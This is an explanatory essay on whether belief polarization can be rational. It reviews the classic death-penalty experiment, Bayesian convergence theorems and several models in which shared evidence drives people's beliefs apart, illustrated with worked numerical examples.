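# Can belief polarization be rational? Models in which different experiences lead people to opposed beliefs

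## What is belief polarization, and why does it look irrational?

Belief polarization occurs when people who disagree about a matter of fact receive the same evidence and end up disagreeing more. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, often with politically charged questions such as whether the death penalty deters murder, and they have usually concluded that somebody is reasoning badly. *Rational social and political polarization* (Singer, Bramson and colleagues, 2018) lists the causes that psychologists have proposed, none of which could justify a belief: biased weighing of evidence, reasoning towards a conclusion one wants, loyalty to a social group, and the wish to escape uncertainty.

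However, a number of philosophers, economists, psychologists and computer scientists have built models in which people who reason well, by some stated standard, still end up with opposed beliefs. In some models this happens because people's earlier experiences differ, and in others because their memory or attention is limited. How much the models prove depends on the meanings of "polarization" and "rational", which vary among writers on the subject.

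### Four phenomena that share a name

*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) defines belief polarization as two people with opposing beliefs both strengthening them after seeing the same data. Suppose two neighbours disagree about whether a lower speed limit has made their street safer. Both read the council's accident figures, and each becomes more confident in their original view. A wider definition counts any growth in the gap between two people's beliefs, even if both move in the same direction by different amounts. Psychologists have been troubled by the narrower case, in which the two move in opposite directions.

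Persistent disagreement is a difference in belief that does not shrink, however much evidence people share. For example, two supporters of a football club might watch the same goalkeeper for ten seasons and differ as much about his ability at the end as at the start. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* (2018), point out that polarization implies persistent disagreement, since people who have moved apart have not come to agree. But people can disagree persistently without polarizing, as the two supporters do, so an argument that reasonable people may continue to disagree does not show that they may move further apart.

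In group polarization, a population splits into subgroups that agree internally and oppose each other. Singer and colleagues give the example of a university faculty dividing over whether students need safe spaces. Social psychologists also use the term for a single group becoming more extreme through discussion, without splitting. For example, mock jurors who all lean towards a small award of damages may settle on a smaller sum than any of them favoured before talking.

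Issue alignment occurs when people's views on separate issues become correlated. For example, you can often guess what an American thinks about gun control from what they think about income inequality, although neither question has much bearing on the other. Dellsén, in *Interthematic Polarization*, observes that this can happen without anyone becoming more extreme. Suppose half the residents of a town favour higher taxes and half favour stricter gun laws. At first all four combinations of views are equally common. Later only two remain, and the town looks like two camps, yet each policy has as many supporters as before. Danenberg (2026), in *Bayesian Polarization*, reserves the word "polarization" for divergence and treats alignment as a distinct but related pattern. Danenberg also reports that scholars disagree about whether Americans' beliefs have really changed or their views only match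 their party more closely.

### The capital-punishment experiment

Most of this literature builds on Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and chose 48 who held strong and consistent views on the death penalty, 24 in favour and 24 against. Each student read about two made-up studies. One compared murder rates in the same states before and after they adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. One study found that the penalty deters murder and the other found the reverse. The experimenters varied which came first and which method went with which finding, so neither finding had the better method overall.

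Each student first read a card giving only the result of one study and reported how far it had changed their views, on a scale from −8 to 8. The student then read how the researchers had gathered their data, what critics had said, and how the researchers had replied. Next, the student rated how well the study had been done and how convincing it was, wrote a short essay explaining the ratings, and again reported any change of view. Each student then repeated all of this with the opposing study.

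Proponents of the death penalty rated the pro-deterrence study 1.4 for persuasiveness on average and the anti-deterrence study −1.8. Opponents rated the same studies −2.1 and 0.1. The table shows the average change that students reported in their attitude to capital punishment. Positive numbers mean a move in its favour.

| What the students had just read | Proponents | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Bare result, pro-deterrence study | +1.3 | +0.4 |
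| Bare result, anti-deterrence study | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Details and criticism, pro-deterrence study | +0.8 | −0.9 |
| Details and criticism, anti-deterrence study | +0.7 | −0.8 |
| Details and criticism, both studies together | +1.5 | −1.7 |

When both groups knew only a study's results, they moved towards its finding, though further when the finding was welcome. Once they had the details, the groups diverged sharply, and each reported moving towards its own side whichever study it was reading. Beliefs about deterrence itself changed in the same way, with final shifts of +1.4 and −1.8.

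Lord and colleagues called the process biased assimilation. People accept findings that fit their views at face value and look for faults in those that don't, so both sides treat mixed evidence as support. One weakness is that the study relied on the students' own estimates of how their views had changed, instead of comparing attitudes recorded before and after. Another is that it had no comparison group that read something else. Later replications have questioned the result on both grounds.

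Lord, Ross and Lepper were less critical of their subjects than many who cite them. They saw nothing wrong with trusting a study more when its result fits a well-supported expectation. A physicist who reads that someone has built a perpetual-motion machine, for example, is right to suspect the apparatus. But they faulted the students for then treating evidence they had judged in light of their opinion as new support for that opinion. Ross was harsher when writing with Anderson in 1982. Nielsen and Stewart quote their verdict that such behaviour stands "in contrast to any normative strategy imaginable".

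### Bayes' rule and mixed evidence

The reason for so strong a verdict becomes clear from the most widely used theory of how to revise a belief. A Bayesian agent is someone who holds probabilities and revises them by Bayes' rule. The prior is the probability that the agent gives to a claim before taking in a piece of evidence, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. The likelihood is how probable the evidence would be if a given claim were true. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability for a claim divided by the probability against it, so that a probability of 0.75 makes odds of 3 to 1:

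posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises the agent's confidence and a ratio below 1 lowers it.

Suppose Ann gives the claim that the death penalty deters murder a probability of 0.75 (odds of 3 to 1), and Ben gives it 0.25 (odds of 1 to 3). A study then reports fewer murders in states with the death penalty. Both think there was a 60 per cent chance of such a report if the penalty deters murder and a 20 per cent chance if it does not, so the likelihood ratio is 3. Ann's odds rise to 9 to 1, a probability of 0.9, and Ben's rise to 1 to 1, a probability of 0.5. They still disagree, but both have moved in the same direction. A second study of equal quality then reports the opposite, with a likelihood ratio of one third, and Ann returns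 to 0.75 and Ben to 0.25.

Evenly mixed evidence should not change either person's beliefs, but the students in Lord and colleagues' study reported that theirs had changed.

The disagreement shrinks if the evidence strongly favours one side. Suppose five independent studies each have a ratio of 3 in favour of deterrence, giving a combined ratio of 3⁵ = 243. Ann's odds rise to 729 to 1 and Ben's to 81 to 1, which are probabilities of about 0.999 and 0.988. Ann's odds are still nine times Ben's, as at the start, but their probabilities now differ by only about 0.01. Statisticians call this the priors "washing out".

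The gap can also grow for a while without anything unusual happening. If Ben had started at 0.01 and Ann at 0.5, the first study would have moved them to about 0.03 and 0.75. Both would have moved towards deterrence, but the gap between them would have grown from 0.49 to 0.72. As long as they assign the same likelihoods, one study cannot make Ann more confident of the claim and Ben less. That condition matters because Bayes' rule on its own does not require two people to assign the same likelihoods.

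### Why convergence seemed to be the rational outcome

Three theorems did much to turn this picture into a general expectation that rational people who share evidence will agree. Nielsen and Stewart call this expectation the optimistic thesis about learning and reject it.

Joseph Doob's 1949 theorem concerns one person learning from a long run of observations, each drawn independently from the same source. If that person is a Bayesian, their posterior will settle on the truth with probability 1, provided that different hypotheses predict different patterns of data. As Danenberg explains, no amount of data can separate a false hypothesis from the true one if both fit every possible observation equally well. The guarantee may also fail for possibilities to which the person's prior gives no weight. Someone who begins completely certain that a coin is fair will never learn that it is bent, and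 this does not contradict the theorem. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (2018) describes this as a standing criticism, and adds that when there are infinitely many unknown quantities, there can be very many exceptions even under a prior that looks sensible. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) points out that if the same stream of data leads two people to the truth, it also leads them to agree.

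In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins studied two people who start with different priors about an endless sequence of events and then watch it unfold together. If neither gives probability zero to anything the other considers possible, each can be certain that their forecasts of the whole remaining future will converge. The observations need not be independent or come from one stable source. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, summarizes the result as saying that all rational agents who are "not too opinionated" will agree, given enough common data.

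QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a set of lecture notes, has a simulation of this kind of learning. A sceptic expects a coin to land heads about 11 per cent of the time and an optimist expects 89 per cent. The coin in fact lands heads 65 per cent of the time. After 600 tosses their forecasts for the next toss are about 0.64 and 0.65. (For a coin with one fixed bias the guarantee strictly comes from a neighbouring theorem, as the notes point out.)

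The condition in Blackwell and Dubins's theorem is stricter than it sounds. Suppose one observer is certain that the coin lands heads 30 per cent of the time and another is certain of 70 per cent. Both accept that any finite run of tosses could occur, so no such run can refute either of them. But they disagree about what is possible in the long run, because each is sure of a frequency that the other has ruled out. Their beliefs will therefore never get any closer, however many tosses they watch.

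Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem is about agents who have a common prior and private information. QuantEcon contrasts them with Blackwell and Dubins's agents, who have different priors and common information. Suppose the posteriors of two of Aumann's agents for some claim are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end. Then the two posteriors must be equal. Each agent treats the other's posterior as evidence of the other's private information, so a remaining difference would be a reason to revise further. The theorem does not apply to people who started from different priors, or who have not learned what the other now thinks.

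None of this strictly shows that the Stanford students were irrational. Doob's theorem and Blackwell and Dubins's theorem describe what happens as shared evidence accumulates without limit. They leave open whether two people's beliefs can move apart along the way, and the students read only two studies. The calculation with Ann and Ben is what makes the students' behaviour look wrong, but it depends on the assumption that both sides interpret each study in the same way.

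### What "rational" can mean

Bayes' rule is one standard of rationality, and Nielsen and Stewart describe it as a leading contender for the ideal. It specifies how a person should move from a prior belief to a posterior one given new evidence, but it constrains the prior much less. A man who starts out almost certain that his neighbours are spies can update correctly on every new fact and remain almost certain.

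Singer and colleagues use another standard, on which a belief is rational when the person's reasons support it. A reason is a consideration for or against the claim, such as a shopkeeper's statement that the accused bought the knife. Whether a belief meets this standard depends only on the reasons the person now holds, not on their priors or how they acquired those reasons.

Bounded rationality means doing as well as one can given limits on memory, attention or computation. It is a better standard for judging habits and policies than for judging single beliefs. Nobody can remember everything said in a six-week trial, so a juror is not at fault merely for forgetting some of it, but some ways of choosing what to remember are better than others.

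The same person can be rational by one of these standards and irrational by another. Suppose the juror has forgotten a weak alibi, and everything she still remembers points to guilt. Her reasons support her belief in guilt. If forgetting weak evidence was a sensible way to use a limited memory, she has also done well within her limits. But she has not reasoned as an ideal Bayesian would, because an ideal Bayesian never forgets evidence.

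Kelly, in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), separates two questions in judging the students. How long they should spend looking for flaws in a study is a practical question, and the answer may depend on whether they have a flight to catch. How confident they should be once they have finished looking depends only on what their evidence supports.

### Do they have the same evidence?

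The students on both sides received the same new evidence but came to it with different past experiences, so the usual description of them as having "the same evidence" can mislead. What it is reasonable to conclude from a report depends on everything else one knows. For example, a reader who remembers three earlier studies with the same defect can fairly think less of a fourth.

Kelly argues that two people who have seen all the same data can still end up with different evidence. Suppose state A has the death penalty and a lower murder rate than its neighbour B. Someone who already believes that the death penalty deters murder accepts that explanation and looks no further. Someone who disbelieves it looks for another explanation, and may find a good one. The sceptic then has a reason to treat the figures as weaker support for deterrence, because how strongly data support a hypothesis depends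 in part on which rival explanations a person is aware of. Kelly calls the data themselves evidence in the narrow sense. Evidence in the broad sense is everything a person is aware of that bears on what it is reasonable to believe, including the rival explanations. After this has happened several times, the two people have the same evidence in the narrow sense but not in the broad sense.

This distinction helps in applying a principle most philosophers accept, that the order in which evidence arrives should make no difference to what one ought to believe in the end. Kelly uses the principle against anyone who simply discounts unwelcome findings. If two equally reliable experts contradict each other, such a person will side with whichever spoke first, even if the order was arbitrary. The principle also counts against the view of Lord and colleagues that their students were entitled to discount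 studies that clashed with a well-supported opinion. But Kelly thinks it does not count against someone who examined unwelcome evidence more closely and found a real flaw. The order of the evidence affected which considerations that person came to have, but the belief is the right one given those considerations.

This defence makes the rule that people with the same evidence should agree true but nearly useless. If every difference in background counts as a difference in evidence, hardly any two people ever have the same evidence, so the rule could no longer be used to criticise the Stanford students or anyone else. A Bayesian can describe the role of background more exactly. A person's past can affect both the prior and the likelihoods, and the likelihoods determine which way a new report moves that person's belief.

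## How can one piece of evidence push two Bayesians apart?

When Ann and Ben assigned the same likelihoods to a study of the death penalty, Bayes' rule moved them in the same direction. Their question had only two answers, but many questions have more, such as whether the death penalty has no effect on murder, a small effect or a large one. Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff (2013) proved in *Polarization and Ambiguity* that Bayesians who agree on the likelihoods cannot polarize on such questions either.

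### One question with agreed likelihoods

The theorem relies on stochastic dominance, a way of comparing two people's beliefs about a quantity. Ann's beliefs stochastically dominate Ben's if, for every threshold, Ann assigns at least as high a probability as Ben does to the quantity exceeding it. Suppose Ann assigns probabilities of 0.2 to no effect, 0.3 to a small effect and 0.5 to a large effect, while Ben assigns 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Ann's beliefs dominate Ben's because she assigns 0.8 to there being some effect, compared with his 0.5, and 0.5 to a large effect, compared with his 0.2.

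Baliga and colleagues say that Ann and Ben polarize if Ann's new beliefs dominate her old ones, Ben's old beliefs dominate his new ones, and at least one person's beliefs have changed. No evidence can polarize two Bayesians in this sense if the quantity they are judging has a finite number of possible values, neither person rules out a value that the other allows, and both agree on how likely the evidence is under each value.

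Danenberg sets out the proof, which starts from Bayes' rule. Your probability for a value rises if the evidence was more likely under that value than you expected it to be overall, and falls if it was less likely. To polarize, Ben must not lose confidence in the lowest value and Ann must not gain any. The evidence must therefore have been at least as likely under the lowest value as Ben expected overall, and at most as likely as Ann expected. So Ann gave the evidence at least as high an overall probability as Ben did. The same reasoning about the highest value shows that Ben gave it at least as high a probability as Ann did. So the two probabilities must be equal, and neither person changes their probability for the lowest or highest value. Repeating the argument for the values in between shows that those probabilities do not change either.

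The theorem rules out only divergence at every threshold, so people can still move apart at one of them. Jern and colleagues describe a supporter and an opponent of the death penalty who rate its deterrent effect from 1 to 4 and call it effective if the strength is 3 or 4. The supporter gives the four strengths probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and the opponent gives them the reverse. Each study has a 0.7 chance of finding the true strength and a 0.1 chance of finding each of the others. Both people then see one study that finds a strength of 1 and another that finds 4. The supporter's probability that the penalty is effective rises from 0.8 to 0.85, and the opponent's falls from 0.2 to 0.15. A survey on whether the death penalty works would record this as polarization. But the supporter's probability that the strength is only 1 also rises, from 0.1 to 0.13, so the two have not polarized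 in Baliga and colleagues' sense.

In their own explanation of polarization, Baliga and colleagues abandon Bayes' rule. The people in their model are averse to ambiguity, meaning they dislike gambles with unknown odds. They plan their predictions in advance and partly hedge them toward one half, which is equally far from the truth whichever answer is right. To follow the plan once evidence arrives, they sometimes have to revise their beliefs in a direction Bayes' rule would not allow. If they start with sufficiently extreme and opposite beliefs, they move further apart after evidence that favours neither side. Even ambiguity-averse people do not polarize after the strongest evidence available for either answer.

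### Doubts about the source

Bayesians can polarize without giving up Bayes' rule if they are also unsure about a second matter, such as the reliability of a source.

Suppose a local news site reports on the council's plans. Cara and Dan both start by treating every accuracy from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely for the site. Cara then checks eight of its reports and finds them all right, while Dan checks eight others and finds them all wrong. With this uniform prior, someone who has seen a source be right k times out of n should expect its next report to be right with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2). Cara therefore expects the site's next report to be right with probability 0.9, and Dan with probability 0.1.

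A rumour now spreads that the council will close the library. Cara gives it a probability of 0.4 and Dan gives it 0.6. The site reports that the library will stay open. Cara thinks the probability of this report was 0.1 if the rumour is true and 0.9 if it is false, so her likelihood ratio is 1/9. Her odds fall from 2 to 3 down to 2 to 27, a probability of about 0.07. Dan's likelihood ratio is 9, so his odds rise from 3 to 2 up to 27 to 2, a probability of about 0.93.

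Both have followed Bayes' rule, and they agree on how likely a denial is given the site's accuracy and the truth about the library. They differ only over which accuracies are probable, and this gives them different likelihoods for the rumour itself. If they had pooled their sixteen earlier cases, both would have expected the site to be right with probability (8 + 1)/(16 + 2), or one half. The likelihood ratio would then have been 1, and Cara would have stayed at 0.4 and Dan at 0.6.

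Cara could not have predicted that she would become more sceptical, because a confirmation would have raised her to 0.86, and her expected later probability was still 0.4. (This is the martingale property, which all Bayesians satisfy.)

Dan moves towards the rumour only because he expects the site to be wrong more than half the time. If he thought it was right half the time, he would ignore the denial and stay at 0.6. People do sometimes treat a denial as a confession, but they need a stronger reason to do so than to ignore the speaker.

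The result also depends on who trusts the site. If Cara had started at 0.6 and Dan at 0.4, the denial would have taken her to 0.14 and him to 0.86. The gap would still have grown, from 0.2 to about 0.71, but they would have changed sides. To explain why existing opinions grow stronger, a model has to explain why those opinions correlate with particular views of the source.

### When a second matter makes a difference

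Jern and colleagues give a general rule for when a second matter can have this effect. They represent each situation as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which facts influence the probabilities of others. They assume that two people agree on the diagram and the strength of every influence, and may differ only in their priors about the facts that have no arrows leading into them. If some path from those facts to the evidence bypasses the disputed hypothesis, the two people may move in opposite directions on the hypothesis. Otherwise, they must move in the same direction.

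Their simplest example is an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Alice and Bob glance at the board and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that he is the better player, while Bob thinks Jones is playing white and concludes the reverse. The colour of Smith's pieces affects what the board looks like but not who is the better player, so the diagram has a path to the evidence that does not go through the hypothesis. Diagrams with such a path also allow two people to move in opposite directions towards each other, so anyone who accepts that convergence as rational has no general reason to reject divergence.

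Jern and colleagues also use the rule to reinterpret the capital-punishment experiment. Suppose students think that each study has a 90 per cent chance of reaching the right answer if most experts are right about deterrence. If most experts are wrong, their bias works against the truth and the chance falls to 50 per cent. Two conflicting studies are then more likely if the experts are wrong (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25) than if they are right (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). A supporter of the death penalty is 80 per cent sure that it deters murder and 80 per cent sure that most experts think otherwise. The conflicting studies make her more confident that the experts are wrong, so her confidence in deterrence rises to 88 per cent. The confidence of an opponent with the opposite views falls from 20 per cent to 12 per cent.

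This explanation requires both camps to believe that the experts are against them, but nobody asked the students whether they believed this. Jern and colleagues claim only that the experiment cannot rule out explanations of this kind. Their model also predicts that supporters who read the anti-deterrence study second would move back, but they moved slightly further towards deterrence.

To test whether divergence needs carefully chosen probabilities, Jern and colleagues filled them in at random, 20,000 times in each simulation. They used three diagrams that permit divergence, and two people moved apart in 5 to 12 per cent of trials. So the probabilities do not have to be very special, although these simulations do not show how often people meet such situations in life.

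They then tested the idea on 417 people recruited online, who had to diagnose an imaginary patient. The patient had one of four diseases, two in each of two classes, and a chart showed how common each disease was. Participants then saw two conflicting test results. In one condition, one test indicated the most common disease and the other indicated the rarest, which belonged to the opposite class. A Bayesian would dismiss the result indicating the rarest disease and become more confident about which class the patient's disease belonged to. When the experimenters also asked which test was more likely to be accurate, 43 per cent of participants became more confident, compared with 22 per cent of a control group whose tests named only the class. Without that question, the most common response was to become less confident. The participants' priors affected how they responded to conflicting evidence,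 but many did not respond as Bayesians would.

### From pairs to populations

Lord and colleagues found that supporters as a group moved one way and opponents the other. The chess example does not explain this pattern. If the people who think Smith is playing white are no more likely than others to have rated him highly beforehand, some pairs of spectators will move apart and others together, but on average the spectators will be no more divided than before.

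In *Apparent Bias*, Benoît and Dubra (2019) explain why a whole population might divide. They discuss an experiment by Plous (1991) in which supporters and opponents of nuclear deterrence both became more convinced of their original view after reading about a false alarm that put American forces on alert for three minutes. The story is reassuring to someone who thinks safeguards matter most, since the safeguards worked, but worrying to someone who thinks the main warning system matters most, since it failed. Benoît and Dubra point out that most of the subjects already knew about the incident. Those who cared most about safeguards would have found it reassuring the first time, which may be why they supported deterrence when they arrived, and they would find further details reassuring too.

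Benoît and Dubra call evidence equivocal if it supports a claim under one view of a second matter and counts against it under another. They consider experts who have all seen the same earlier evidence but have different private information about the second matter. New evidence can split these experts, so that everyone above some level of belief in the claim moves up and everyone below it moves down. This happens if and only if the new evidence is equivocal and the earlier evidence favoured the claim more strongly under the same view that makes the new evidence support it.

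Their main example is again the death penalty. Everyone starts by giving deterrence a probability of 50 per cent. The second question is why states adopt the penalty. If they do so because murder is rising, then murder would have gone up in 80 per cent of them without it. If they do so for unrelated political reasons, it would have gone up in only 10 per cent. If the penalty deters murder, it turns one in ten of those rises into a fall. Suppose a study finds that murder rose in one state that adopted the penalty and fell in another. This result is evidence for deterrence if states adopt the penalty because murder is rising, and evidence against it if they adopt it for political reasons.

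One person's experience leads them to give the rising-murder explanation a 17.1 per cent chance, while another's leads them to give it 1.3 per cent. After the study, their beliefs in deterrence are 50.1 and 47.9 per cent. A second study with the same mixed result moves them to 53.0 and 46.2 per cent. In the wider population, the second study raises the belief of everyone who was above 48.5 per cent and lowers the belief of everyone who was below it. These changes are small, but they go in the direction of people's existing opinions even though no one is biased, because the first study produced those opinions in the same way.

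Two people can also polarize over evidence that is not equivocal. Suppose the second study had instead found that murder rose in both states. That counts against deterrence whichever explanation is right. But it also makes the rising-murder explanation more likely, and both people now think deterrence is more probable if that explanation is true. For the person who took the explanation more seriously, this indirect effect slightly outweighs the direct one, and their belief in deterrence rises from 50.1 to 50.2 per cent. The other person's falls from 47.9 to 47.7 per cent. Benoît and Dubra prove that evidence of this sort can divide pairs of people but never a whole population, because people who are already sure of either explanation all move in the same direction.

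Unlike most theories of bias, Benoît and Dubra's account implies that mixed evidence of an unfamiliar kind should not polarize a population, since people's existing opinions did not depend on how they would interpret it. They find some support for this in experiments by Miller and colleagues (1993), who observed polarization over capital punishment but not over affirmative action, and suggested that their subjects knew less about the arguments over affirmative action. Benoît and Dubra note that Miller and colleagues did not design the experiments to test this theory.

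### Disagreement that survives unlimited evidence

The people in Benoît and Dubra's model eventually agree. Murder rises in 72, 80, 9 or 10 per cent of the states that adopt the death penalty, depending on whether it works and why states adopt it. These percentages differ, so enough data will reveal which combination is true. Until then, a mixed study can push the people with the strongest opinions further apart, even as the population as a whole converges.

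Cara and Dan are worse off. Suppose the news site goes on publishing independent reports about the library, all with the same unknown accuracy, and 70 per cent of them are denials. One possibility is that the library will stay open and the site is right 70 per cent of the time. Another is that it will close and the site is right 30 per cent of the time. Both fit the reports equally well, however many there are, so Cara and Dan have to fall back on what they thought of the site beforehand:

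final odds of closure = prior odds × (prior weight on an accuracy of 0.3 ÷ prior weight on an accuracy of 0.7)

After eight correct reports, Cara weights each accuracy in proportion to its eighth power, so her ratio is (0.3/0.7)⁸, or about 0.001. Dan's ratio is (0.7/0.3)⁸, or about 880. Her probability of closure ends below 0.001 and his above 0.999.

This is consistent with Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, which is about forecasts of future evidence. Cara and Dan come to agree that about 70 per cent of future reports will be denials. They still disagree about the library because the reports alone can never settle the question. To resolve their disagreement, they would have to check the site's reports on other subjects.

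Cara and Dan have very different opinions of the site, but even small doubts about the evidence can prevent agreement. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement Under Bayesian Learning*, begin with models in which people know how the evidence depends on the truth, and therefore come to agree. They prove that if people are even slightly unsure about this, a substantial disagreement can remain after infinitely many observations.

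A change to the library example shows how a tiny doubt could matter so much. Suppose Cara and Dan are both 99.9 per cent sure that the site is right 80 per cent of the time. They divide the remaining 0.1 per cent between accuracies of 0.7 and 0.3, Cara in the ratio 9 to 1 and Dan in the ratio 1 to 9. If 70 per cent of an endless run of reports are denials, an accuracy of 80 per cent is no longer credible, because it would have produced either 80 or 20 per cent denials. Only the remaining 0.1 per cent now counts, and its size cancels out of the calculation. Cara's probability ends at 0.07 and Dan's at 0.93, and the result would be the same if they had begun with a doubt of one in a million. The example is extreme, since both would have thought such a run of reports very unlikely. Small doubts do not always have large effects, and Acemoglu and colleagues also work out the conditions under which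 they do.

According to Jansson's *Modelling cultural evolution* (2026), Nielsen and Stewart show that Bayesians' differences can persist or even widen, for instance if one person gives zero probability to something that another considers possible. Suppose Ann and Ben want to know whether a coin came from mint X or mint Y. Ann is certain that X's coins land heads 70 per cent of the time and Y's 30 per cent, and Ben is certain of the reverse. Ann starts with a probability of 0.6 for X, and Ben with 0.4. If the coin lands heads in 70 per cent of a very long run of tosses, Ann becomes almost sure that it came from X and Ben becomes almost sure that it came from Y.

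Whether this counts as polarization depends on the measure. Nielsen and Stewart consider two. One compares people's beliefs about a single event, and the other is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two people give to any event. Ann and Ben polarize about the mint by the first measure. But their total variation distance was already at its maximum of 1 before the first toss, because Ann was certain of a theory that Ben had ruled out, so by the second measure they only continued to disagree.

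### Evidence that connects two issues

So far, people have used their beliefs about the second matter to interpret evidence about the first. People also have opinions about many related questions, and they may learn how the answers are connected. *Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) summarizes two earlier papers by Freeborn (2023, 2024), who represents all of a person's beliefs as one Bayesian network. Background beliefs, such as worldviews or opinions about who can be trusted, sit near the top. People in the model agree on how the beliefs depend on one another and on how reliable the shared evidence is, and differ only in their priors. Even so, they can polarize on particular questions or split into factions with matching beliefs. Freeborn also finds that shared evidence can bring people's beliefs closer together as a whole while driving them apart on the questions that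 interest them most.

For example, Eve and Finn disagree about whether a new bus lane will speed up traffic and whether the city's traffic model is sound. An audit then shows that the lane will help if the model is sound and will not help otherwise.

| | Eve before | Finn before | Eve after | Finn after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model sound, lane helps | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Model sound, lane does not help | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
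| Model unsound, lane helps | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Model unsound, lane does not help | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

The total variation distance between Eve's and Finn's beliefs falls from 0.5 to 0.43, and their beliefs about the model move slightly closer together. But Eve's probability that the lane will help rises from 0.55 to 0.71, while Finn's falls from 0.45 to 0.29.

In Danenberg's model, people can move apart on every issue at once. Two people in his example are unsure which policies are best on the economy and on immigration. Each policy can be low (more liberal) or high (more conservative). They then learn that the best policies are either both low or both high, and this evidence is equally likely in either case.

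| Economy, immigration | Liberal before | Conservative before | Liberal after | Conservative after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | 3/8 | 1/8 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Low, high | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| High, low | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| High, high | 1/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

On both issues, the liberal's probability that the low policy is best rises from 5/8 to 3/4, while the conservative's falls from 3/8 to 1/4. Their earlier probabilities were closer to 1/2 because the best answer might have been mixed. If they had learned instead that it was mixed, both would have ended at 1/2 on each issue and agreed.

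For the divergence to last however much evidence arrives, the evidence must leave at least two possibilities that it can never tell apart. With two issues, Danenberg proves that a set of remaining possibilities can produce lasting divergence on both of them, for some pair of priors, if and only if it meets three conditions. (The proof sets aside special cases in which the two people's priors coincide at some threshold.)

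- **Spanning.** The remaining possibilities include the lowest and highest values on each issue, and so do the possibilities that the evidence has ruled out.
- **Balance.** The evidence does not favour low or high answers overall. It would do so if, for some cut-off on each issue, every combination on the low side of both remained possible and every combination on the high side of both did not, or the reverse.
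- **Non-compensation.** The evidence does not set the issues against each other. It would do so if, for some cut-off on each issue, every remaining combination were on the high side of one and the low side of the other.

When each issue has only two possible answers, only evidence that the answers match meets all three conditions. With more possible answers, other evidence can also qualify, such as evidence that the best policies are neither both at the lowest extreme nor both at the highest. Danenberg has no complete set of conditions for three or more issues.

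He suggests that people may polarize as they come to see certain mixtures of opinions as inconsistent, such as Marxist economics with strict social traditionalism. But the evidence in his example is about which policies are best. Voters who learn only that most politicians hold matching views would need a further reason to think that the best policies match as well.

Danenberg also proves that some stronger forms of polarization are impossible for Bayesians. One would require people to diverge on combinations of issues as well as on each issue, so that the liberal became less confident that both policies should be high while the conservative became more confident. But in his example, the liberal's probability that both should be high rises from 1/8 to 1/4, and the conservative's rises from 3/8 to 3/4. Unlimited evidence rules out the same combinations for everyone and raises the probability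 of all the others, so people cannot permanently diverge in this way.

One piece of evidence can push two Bayesians apart temporarily. Suppose a report is certain to appear if both policies should be low, has a 50 per cent chance of appearing if both should be high, and cannot appear if one should be high and the other low. A liberal who was nearly certain of "both low" expected the report, and becomes less confident of "both high". A conservative who gave "both high" a probability of 0.9 and "both low" only 0.02 becomes more confident of "both high", raising its probability to about 0.96, mainly because the report rules out mixed answers. However, the report is more likely if both policies should be low, so a long series of such reports would reveal the truth to both.

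The strongest kind of polarization extends stochastic dominance to several issues. It requires divergence on every event that higher answers make more likely, including the event that at least one policy should be high. The liberal would have to become more confident that both policies should be low and less confident that both should be high, while the conservative did the opposite. No evidence can cause this, by the same argument that Baliga and colleagues used for the lowest and highest values of a single quantity.

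### Are the models just putting the disagreement into the priors?

A sceptic might say that these models assume what they are meant to explain. If two people move apart only because they started with different priors, they already disagreed, and the evidence only revealed the disagreement.

The objection is weaker against Cara and Dan, who started with the same prior about the news site and came to different views of it through experience. One way to check whether experience explains a divergence is to imagine people pooling what they have seen. If Cara and Dan did this, the site's denial would no longer change either one's belief in the rumour. In Benoît and Dubra's model, too, everyone starts from a common prior, and private information accounts for all the differences. The library example does not explain why Cara first gave the rumour a probability of 0.4 and Dan 0.6, but weak private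 evidence on each side would be enough to produce that difference.

Danenberg gives the liberal and the conservative no history, but one is easy to invent. Suppose both began by giving each of the four combinations a probability of 1/4. The liberal then had an experience whose likelihoods under the four combinations were in the ratio 3 : 2 : 2 : 1, and the conservative had one with the ratio 1 : 2 : 2 : 3. These experiences would produce the priors in the table. If the two pooled their experiences, the ratio would be 3 : 4 : 4 : 3, and both would give 1/2 to the low policy on each issue, before and after learning that the answers match. But one can invent such a history for any two priors that give some probability to the same possibilities, so being able to invent one proves little. A defender of the model has to show that people really had experiences of this kind.

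Experience cannot explain Ann and Ben's beliefs about the two mints. Each is certain that the other's theory is false. Sound evidence never rules out the truth, so at least one of them must be more certain than their evidence allows. It is also hard to see how experience could determine how someone divides a one-in-a-million doubt, since people rarely learn much about things that almost never happen. Whether every prior is a reasonable starting point is a separate question.

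If people are unsure how to interpret what they observe, a long shared history may leave them as far apart as they began. This possibility challenges economists' usual defense of the assumption of common priors, which is that long shared experience has already given everyone much the same prior. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz note this defense in *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World*, an earlier version of their argument.

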